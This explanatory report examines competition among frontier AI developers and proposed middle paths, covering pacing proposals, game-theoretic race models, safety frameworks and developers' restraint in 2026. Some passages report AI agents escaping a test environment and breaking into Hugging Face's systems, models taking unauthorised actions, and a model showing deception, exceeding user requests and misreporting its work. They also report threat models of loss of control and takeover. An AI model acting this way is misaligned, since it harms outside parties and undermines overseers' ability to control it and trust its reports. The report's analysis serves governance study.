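# Letting AI developers compete safely: proposals for a middle path, with roles for governments and the public

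## What a middle path means and why it is being proposed

Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their models write software, answer questions and help with research. Increasingly, the models also work as agents, which means they carry out a user's task on a computer without step-by-step instructions.

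Frontier developers compete for customers, investors, skilled staff and computing power ("compute"). Success in one helps with the others, because revenue pays for compute, compute makes better models, and better models bring in revenue. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) puts the combined revenue growth of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. At that rate, a few months' delay means a large loss of revenue, and a company that holds a model back for more testing bears that loss alone.

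Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, names three main dangers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first is misuse, where someone uses a model to do harm, such as attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon. The second is loss of control, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and they cannot correct or stop it. The third is economic disruption, especially the prospect that many people lose their jobs faster than they can find new ones. Amodei adds that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, in which companies cut safety work because their rivals might, and that this race makes all three dangers worse.

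A middle path lets several developers keep competing, under limits on risk that someone outside the companies can check. A ban or a state monopoly would not count, because either would end the competition. A company's promise to behave well would not count either, because outsiders cannot tell whether the company is keeping it.

### The alternatives

The strongest supporters of open competition almost all accept some regulation, but they argue that ordinary law and ordinary markets are enough. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the economic case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that firms need to try rival ideas because nobody knows beforehand which will work, and that this trial and error stops once officials choose the firms and the applications. He would deal with AI's harms through broad-based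 taxes and generally applicable regulations. President Trump makes a geopolitical case. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reported his view that whoever wins with AI wins. Trump and his allies regard the industry's own warnings as overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

Critics answer that competition among AI developers rewards the wrong thing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf calls an outright race for market share and investors' money a recipe for the worst outcomes. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, raise a different objection. They write that they have seen no credible account of how light regulation would remain stable,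 since governments will step in once AI becomes important enough to their militaries and economies.

Barnett and Scher want the opposite, a worldwide halt. They argue that developers are on course to build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every activity of strategic importance, with little understanding of how such systems work and no robust way to steer them. They want governments to first build the technical and legal means to stop frontier work everywhere, which they call an Off Switch. Governments would then halt that work until researchers have good reason to think they can continue safely, which might take decades. The Off Switch should appeal even to people who do not share their fears, because building it does not commit anyone to using it.

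Some legislators have taken up a version of this. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it.

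Many people who fear AI still reject a pause. They worked out many of their reasons in 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's account of a debate that year among people who all thought AI dangerous, the organisers could not find one participant to defend the six-month proposal. Chips would keep improving during a pause, so companies would make one large jump at the end instead of several small steps, which are easier to learn from. The least careful companies might also ignore the pause while the most careful complied. A longer ban would get harder to enforce as training became cheaper, because it would have to cover increasingly ordinary computers.

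Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, adds that a worldwide regime of restraint tends to concentrate power and could give authoritarian states an advantage. But he thinks people overestimate how hard it would be to reach agreement. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country gets there first, 60 percent if the other does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If you expect the other country to rush, you do better to rush too, because getting there first lowers the risk and leaves you in charge. But if you expect it to hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10 percent to 50, and it is hard to see what prize would justify that. Each country therefore does best to match the other, and mutual restraint can last once it has begun. Carlsmith chose the numbers for illustration, and he grants that the logic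 fails if one side does not believe in the danger.

A single state-run project would remove the rivalry between developers. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants it out of the hands of oligarchs. Another argument is that if one badly built system could cause a catastrophe, each additional independent project adds to the risk. A single project with government security might also protect its models better.

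The usual objection to merging Western projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds, is that it would concentrate power. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note from the group Forethought, examines the question. With no rivals, fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The government could write checks and balances into the project but could also drop them later, whereas a company in a market has to keep selling to the public to survive. Forethought tentatively concluded that centralising would probably do more harm than good, partly because governments could fairly easily regulate the worst effects of racing between several Western projects. A middle path depends on the same assumption, which Forethought offered as a best guess.

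Barnett and Scher rated these alternatives against four dangers:

| Alternative | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation of competing companies | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |

The ratings are the judgement of two people who favour a halt, though they acknowledge that a halt is difficult to implement, delays AI's benefits, and is not a complete strategy. Still, the top row is a fair challenge to supporters of a middle path, who need to explain how outside checks would lower its ratings for misuse and loss of control while the companies keep competing.

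### Why 2026

All of these positions existed by 2024. Two things made the choice urgent in 2026, and the first was that AI began to speed up AI research. Models now do part of the work of building their successors, and each generation can do more of it than the last. This is called recursive self-improvement. It matters for safety because it leaves less time to test and correct each model before the next one arrives.

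The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

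The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, but research also includes tasks without them. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Competition therefore limited what METR could publish, which is a problem for anyone who wants outsiders to check the companies.

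The second thing was an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reported it in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

### What the employees asked for

That same month, employees of frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior safety staff at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

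The signatories say that society may need more time to deal with new risks, but that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone together. They therefore ask the US government to support international work on technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means slowing AI's improvement without stopping development.

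They do not ask anyone to slow down now. They also leave open what would trigger a slowdown, who would decide on it, and how much to slow down. This let people with rather different aims sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote more cautiously of a "possible need" for coordination, and wanted the companies to start designing it before the government got involved. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders want a way to slow down, but not of how many would use it today.

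### Amodei's plan

Amodei went further in September. Amodei had long described Anthropic's strategy as a middle way, by which he meant that one company could build carefully, succeed commercially, and push rivals to copy its safety practices. He now argued that this was not enough and that the companies had to slow down. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
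2. Coordination among democracies. Developers in democratic countries settle on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Anthropic's middle way counts as a middle path in the sense used here because the embedded evaluators give outsiders a way to check.

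In November Amodei returned to the subject with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), noting that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had meanwhile called for similar steps across the industry. This time he addressed legislators, with five principles for a law on frontier AI:

- a duty on developers to assess the risks of their models
- tests and audits of those models
- embedded evaluators
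- a speed limit on AI-driven AI research, so that recursive self-improvement never runs unchecked
- pacing of frontier development in general

Amodei still thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense. He asked its supporters what they would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so researchers had little to study. He compares it to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 can do these things, and researchers can use them to learn how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could now greatly reduce the risk. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the July incident but more capable could take over much of the internet.

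The reasoning is less of a reversal than it looks, because one camp in the 2023 debate already held that a pause does most good just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have advanced models to work on. Astral Codex Ten called this the surgical pause and pointed out that nobody may know when that moment has come. Amodei's plan has the same weakness, though METR's findings and the July incident give him more evidence than anyone had in 2023. He still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, citing AI's benefits, the risk that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible.

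Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf agreed with its account of the problem but objected to Anthropic proposing the solution, because the company was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also argued that the industry should not police itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the November proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Federal legislation had largely stalled by then, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected that to change once Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.

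Any middle path has to divide the work among companies, governments and the public. Companies have the models and know the most about them, and they can restrain themselves or agree to restrain one another. Governments can compel companies that won't cooperate, permit agreements that competition law might forbid, and negotiate with other states. The public carries much of the risk but has the least direct influence. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In the 2026 midterms, voters helped pass 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, but they have not yet had a ballot measure on how fast AI models should improve.

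## How competition changes the risks developers take

A developer that would like to be careful can still have good reason to hurry. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. A disaster would destroy the prize, so a developer's expected payoff is its chance of winning, times the chance that no disaster happens, times 100.

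- Both careful: each wins half the time, and the chance of disaster is 2 percent. Each expects 0.5 × 0.98 × 100 = 49.
- One fast, one careful: the fast one wins 80 percent of the time, and the chance of disaster is 10 percent. The fast one expects 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72 and the careful one 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 = 18.
- Both fast: each wins half the time, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. Each expects 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40.

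Suppose you and a rival developer each choose whether to go fast or be careful. If your rival is careful, you get 72 by going fast and 49 by being careful. If your rival goes fast, you get 40 by going fast and 18 by being careful. Going fast is better for you either way, and the same is true for your rival, so you both go fast and get 40, when you could both have had 49 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise from your rival to be careful doesn't help, because you gain slightly more by going fast against a careful rival than against a fast one.

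A penalty of 24 for going fast makes being careful the better choice. Against a careful rival, going fast brings 48 instead of 72, which is less than the 49 from being careful. Against a fast rival, it brings 16, which is less than the 18 from being careful. Both developers are therefore careful, and neither incurs the penalty. Legal liability for harm is one way to impose such a penalty.

These payoffs leave out harm to anyone except the two developers. Suppose a disaster also causes outsiders a loss of 1,000, which doesn't change the developers' payoffs. The outsiders' expected loss is 20 when both developers are careful and 200 when both are fast. Compared with both being careful, racing leaves the developers 18 worse off between them and outsiders 180 worse off. A deal that suited both developers perfectly could therefore still leave everyone else with too much risk.

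The dilemma also depends on how bad a disaster is for the developers themselves. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes two sides that each either build superintelligence or pause. If one side pauses, the other gains by building only if the value of winning outweighs the risk of doom. When doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, pausing becomes the better reply once the chance of doom passes 10 percent. When the two are equally large, the threshold is 50 percent. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side does best to match the other, like Carlsmith's two countries in the previous section. Neither side then needs a penalty to keep to an agreement, but each needs to be sure that the other has paused.

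The invented example is just as sensitive to the losses from a disaster. If a disaster lowered each developer's payoff by a further 300, being careful would give a higher payoff than being fast, whether the rival was careful (43 versus 42) or fast (−12 versus −20). Companies probably don't see the payoffs this way. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so a disaster can't cost them three times the prize. Company leaders can lose their lives, but a commenter on the essay pointed out that they may also expect superintelligence to save them from ageing, which makes the prize bigger too.

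### Rivals' number, hostility and knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a ceiling, µ, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

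The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70 percent chance that the AI works and a 30 percent chance that it causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility on a scale from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

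The ceiling µ determines how much skill matters. When µ is high, differences in skill mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety. When µ is close to zero, cutting safety decides the race, and no team takes any precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own. They first assume that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. With n teams, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or full safety if that comes to 1 or more. The number of teams matters because the extra risk a team takes can harm it only if it wins, and each team wins less often when there are more of them. But a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount no matter how many rivals it has.

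If every team knows every capability, the leader is only as safe as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a close rival therefore takes large risks, while one that is far ahead can afford to be careful. With µ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
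|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing hostility between teams always lowers the risk, and reducing the number of teams usually does. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When both µ and hostility are low, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own. The three recommend merging teams, building trust and agreeing on common aims, but note that secrecy could hinder trust.

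The result about knowledge is a weaker argument against developers being more open about their progress than it seems, because it depends on each team choosing its safety level only once. Under that assumption, a team can use knowledge of a rival's strength only to work out how much risk it must take to win.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion with a model in which two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. If it is high, endless racing is unstable. At intermediate levels, either racing or a slowdown can last, and neither firm can move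 both from one to the other alone. In one numerical example where the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races.

Seeing the rival helps because each firm can make its own restraint depend on the other's. Fudenberg and Koh test this by letting firms hide new capabilities for a while before release, so a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the hidden period is short enough. This setting fits frontier developers better than a single choice does, because they repeatedly release new models and respond to one another. The result supports letting someone see developers' unreleased models.

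The firms in this model care only about their lost profits, so a risk that counts as low because it is too small to make them slow down could still be far too large for everybody else.

### A race in the laboratory

In these models, players calculate their best reply. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies to see how people actually behave. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

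In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also immediately earned a player 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize.

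Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under a 60 percent maximum faced a 30 percent risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data did not support them. People chose Unsafe about as often under the 90 percent maximum as under the 60 percent one, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The two researchers then looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just chosen it.

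Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. The paper takes its title from this finding, but it is weaker than the finding about copying. The pattern appears mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. Even there, it is barely significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out each player's opening move (p = 0.113). After rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe, being behind was not associated with more risk-taking.

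Only part of this applies to companies. The players were individuals in a short game against a single opponent, without regulators, staff or a reputation to protect. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the main worry about AI is harm to other people. Every player also had a rival throughout, so the experiment can't show how the same people would have behaved without competition. It does provide some evidence that one side's risk-taking encourages the other's, which is how a race to the bottom would begin. Only evidence from real companies could show that the ones that are behind are more dangerous.

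### How much faster, and what would slow it

Other economists have tried to quantify the effect of racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers going through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its compute goes to capabilities research. Going faster improves its odds of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all of them stand to gain.

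When the three developers race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

To explain the gap, Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the risk before a developer accepts it. He measures risk as cumulative hazard, which for small values is roughly the probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, but a racing developer requires about 0.083. Of that, 0.0025 reflects ordinary impatience for profits, 0.005 comes from each developer counting only part of the danger it adds, and the remaining 0.075 comes from the fear of losing the prize.

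That breakdown partly reflects Gan's own assumption that racing developers put half their compute into capabilities research. Gan then chose the value of a head start that would make them do so. The 75 percent is also an assumption, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting figure is 25 percent instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent. Below about 12 percent, the calculation no longer works, because no value of a head start would make developers devote half their compute to research. The 18 and 69 months are therefore an illustration of how large the effect could be, not a forecast.

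Gan also finds that if one developer alone adopts the slow pace, its rivals slow down only somewhat and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Making every developer spend more on safety helps, but the developers offset part of the gain by racing faster. When the share of compute for safety rises from 5 to 25 percent, the share for capabilities research rises from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to about 54 percent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race.

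Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, studies when two competing firms choose to release their AI models. Each model gets better and safer the longer its firm waits, but the first firm to release takes the larger share of the market, so both release too early. With a 70 percent share for the first mover, they release at time 0.38, while the best time for society is 2.64. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparison between the two times is meaningful.

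A tax equal to the harm that each release causes moves the date to 0.78 and recovers 54 percent of the lost welfare. It can't recover the rest because developers are still rewarded for being first. In the invented example, the penalty also had to exceed what a developer could gain by going fast, and that gain has no fixed relation to the harm. A minimum standard that forbids release until a model is good enough recovers all of the lost welfare if the regulator sets it at the right level. If the standard is too strict, models arrive too late.

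In Qi's model, compulsory waiting periods are worse than no rule if firms must freeze their AI systems when the wait begins. Firms then declare their systems ready sooner and release inferior ones. If they can keep improving the systems during the wait, the delay makes those systems better and safer.

A more basic assumption is that further development always reduces harm. This fits a chatbot with faults to fix, but not a model that becomes more dangerous as its capabilities increase, which is what Gan assumes, as do Fudenberg and Koh. For such models, Qi's minimum standard would have to measure safety itself, and a model could fail it by being too capable for its safeguards.

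The models mostly agree that more competitors mean more risk. In Qi's model, more firms mean earlier release. In Gan's, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it from safety to speed. Once the market passes a certain size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

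This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent. They all assume that the prize for arriving first is large enough to matter, so it isn't surprising that more competitors means more haste. The models also don't all support the same policy. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that reducing firms' resources can backfire when there are only a few firms, because a firm with more to spend can afford more safety as well as more speed.

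### What competition brings

Taken alone, these results would favour merging the developers, but a middle path keeps several because competition has benefits that the models leave out. Rivals push one another to cut prices and to serve customers whom a monopolist would ignore. Dziuda accepts that competition often benefits consumers and encourages innovation. Gan's model contains no prices or demand, so it can't be used to weigh those benefits against the danger. It does suggest that a limit on research need not end competition for customers, because developers can use the compute they don't spend on research to serve them, although customers would wait longer for better models.

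Competition also spreads power. A business that depends on a single AI supplier has to accept its prices and rules, and a government in that position may find the supplier hard to regulate. With several suppliers, both can switch. Rivals can also expose one another's wrongdoing, as Forethought pointed out. Limits on AI can weaken competition, and Fudenberg and Koh cite some critics of pacing who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

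In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years, in several rounds so that they could respond to one another's reasoning. The five risks they rated most severe included racing between developers or states and the centralisation of power. If organisations and governments carried on as before, the experts gave racing an average 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical countermeasures, that chance fell below 10 percent, but the chance of a catastrophe from centralised power did not. These estimates are opinions rather than measurements, but they count against reducing the danger from racing in ways that make the danger from centralised power worse.

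Some people doubt that AI is a race. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an older Astral Codex Ten essay, argues that winning the races for electricity, cars and computers made Edison, Ford and Gates rich but hardly changed the balance of power between countries. Every developed country now has all three technologies. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't. The essay compares most AI to the stealth bomber, where coming second means having slightly worse planes. On this view, a country two years behind in AI would still have a model, but a weaker one.

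The essay makes one exception, for an AI that improves itself so fast that a small lead becomes unbeatable overnight. But nobody would then have time to correct a faulty system before it became too powerful, so anyone who expects this scenario has strong reason to worry about safety. The author thought it unlikely as long as compute limited progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which is far short of an overnight leap but does make a lead more valuable than it was when the essay appeared.

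The argument works better for countries than for companies. Ford didn't need to shut out every other carmaker to make competing worthwhile. In Gan's model, a developer with a year's head start over two rivals who are level with each other wins only 55 percent of the time, but that advantage is enough to produce the race to catastrophe described above. If a head start matters half as much, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent.

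The same is true of the two developers at the start of this section. Suppose a fast developer beats a careful one 54 percent of the time instead of 80. A developer then does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. It scores 49 rather than 48.6 if the rival is careful, and 41.4 rather than 40 if the rival is fast. Anything that makes coming second less bad, such as customers who can easily switch to a later model, therefore weakens the reason to rush without reducing the number of competitors.

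## Voluntary restraint and competition on safety

Competition can also push developers towards caution if the people they compete for care about it. Amodei calls this the "race to the top". A company adopts a safety practice, and some recruits, customers or journalists favour it for doing so. Rivals see what they are losing and copy the practice.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

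In the invented race in the previous section, a penalty of 24 for going fast made both developers careful. A reward of 24 for being careful would have the same effect. If its rival is careful, a developer would get 73 by being careful and 72 by going fast. If its rival goes fast, it would get 42 by being careful and 40 by going fast. But the reward has to come from people who can see what the company does. A recruit, for example, can read a published policy but can't check how closely the company watches its models during testing, so this kind of competition favours practices that are easy to show.

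Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes the recruiting story but points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may say a practice attracted them even if it didn't. Rivals would then get a false idea of what recruits want. The story also comes from a chief executive whose strategy depends on it. Safety frameworks provide a better test because outsiders can track how they spread.

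### How safety frameworks work and spread

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It sorts these risks into cyberattacks, biological, chemical and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

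Each danger except manipulation has three tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, a tier 1 model is little more useful than a search engine. A tier 2 model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon. A tier 3 model can help an expert develop a dangerous new weapon, or can carry out the whole process itself using laboratory equipment.

OpenAI first runs automated tests as a proxy for the real danger. A low score can help rule out a higher tier, but a high score doesn't prove the model has reached it, so OpenAI also uses evidence such as experts' attempts to make the model misbehave. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. It then adds safeguards and does not deploy the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

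This leaves a lot to the company's judgement. OpenAI decides how much risk is acceptable, and it describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

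Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In October 2023, OpenAI (2023) described the Preparedness Framework it was developing.

OpenAI's framework followed Anthropic's, but groups other than the two developers also influenced it. OpenAI credits the original idea to METR. It described its plans in an update for the British government's AI Safety Summit, which also reported on voluntary commitments it had made in July, before Anthropic published its framework. By 2026, the law was also a factor. OpenAI (2026) explains that a newer framework shows how its practices align with rules in California and the European Union, while the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond those rules. The spread of frameworks therefore shows that developers can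 adopt each other's practices, but it gives little support to the idea that competition alone will lead them to do so.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In its first frameworks, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did, but the frameworks allowed it to revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

Anthropic adjusted the details in 2025. In March it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. In May it narrowed its security standard, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The larger change came in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, keeps what the company plans to do by itself separate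 from what it thinks every developer should do:

| What models can do | What Anthropic plans | What it recommends for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its existing filters, access controls and monitoring | Argue convincingly that neither use nor theft of the model makes a catastrophe significantly more likely |
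| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection | Meet the same test against well-funded teams |
| Automate AI research, or double the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, run ambitious security projects, publish externally reviewed risk reports | Meet the same test against attackers backed by leading states and against malicious insiders, including the chief executive |

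Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation in the first row. In the last row, it plans a list of projects, while its recommendation requires a developer to be able to demonstrate a result. Anthropic writes of its recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened.

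OpenAI had taken a similar step in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework now allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Such clauses can start a race to the bottom on paper, since each company can point to another's weaker rules. GovAI worries that rivals will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still thinks honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, and it values the new risk reports, though these rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. Later updates have added some outside scrutiny. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its management, has been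 able to request external reviews of the reports, and the reviewers have needed its approval.

A conditional promise can also work in the other direction. Anthropic commits to following its industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, this requires firms to see what their rivals are doing, and a framework that each company applies to itself gives rivals little information about this.

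### Restraint that cost something

Developers showed restraint several times in the second half of 2026. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. The pause followed an incident in which an unreleased model reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

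Anthropic also paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that reassigned teams had to meet set security criteria before returning to their old jobs. Product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime.

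On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October and described as state of the art in software engineering, science and other fields. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than the previous model on two tests, one of staying within its authorised task and one of reporting what it had done.

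This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a finished product because of its own tests. But the faults would also have annoyed paying customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

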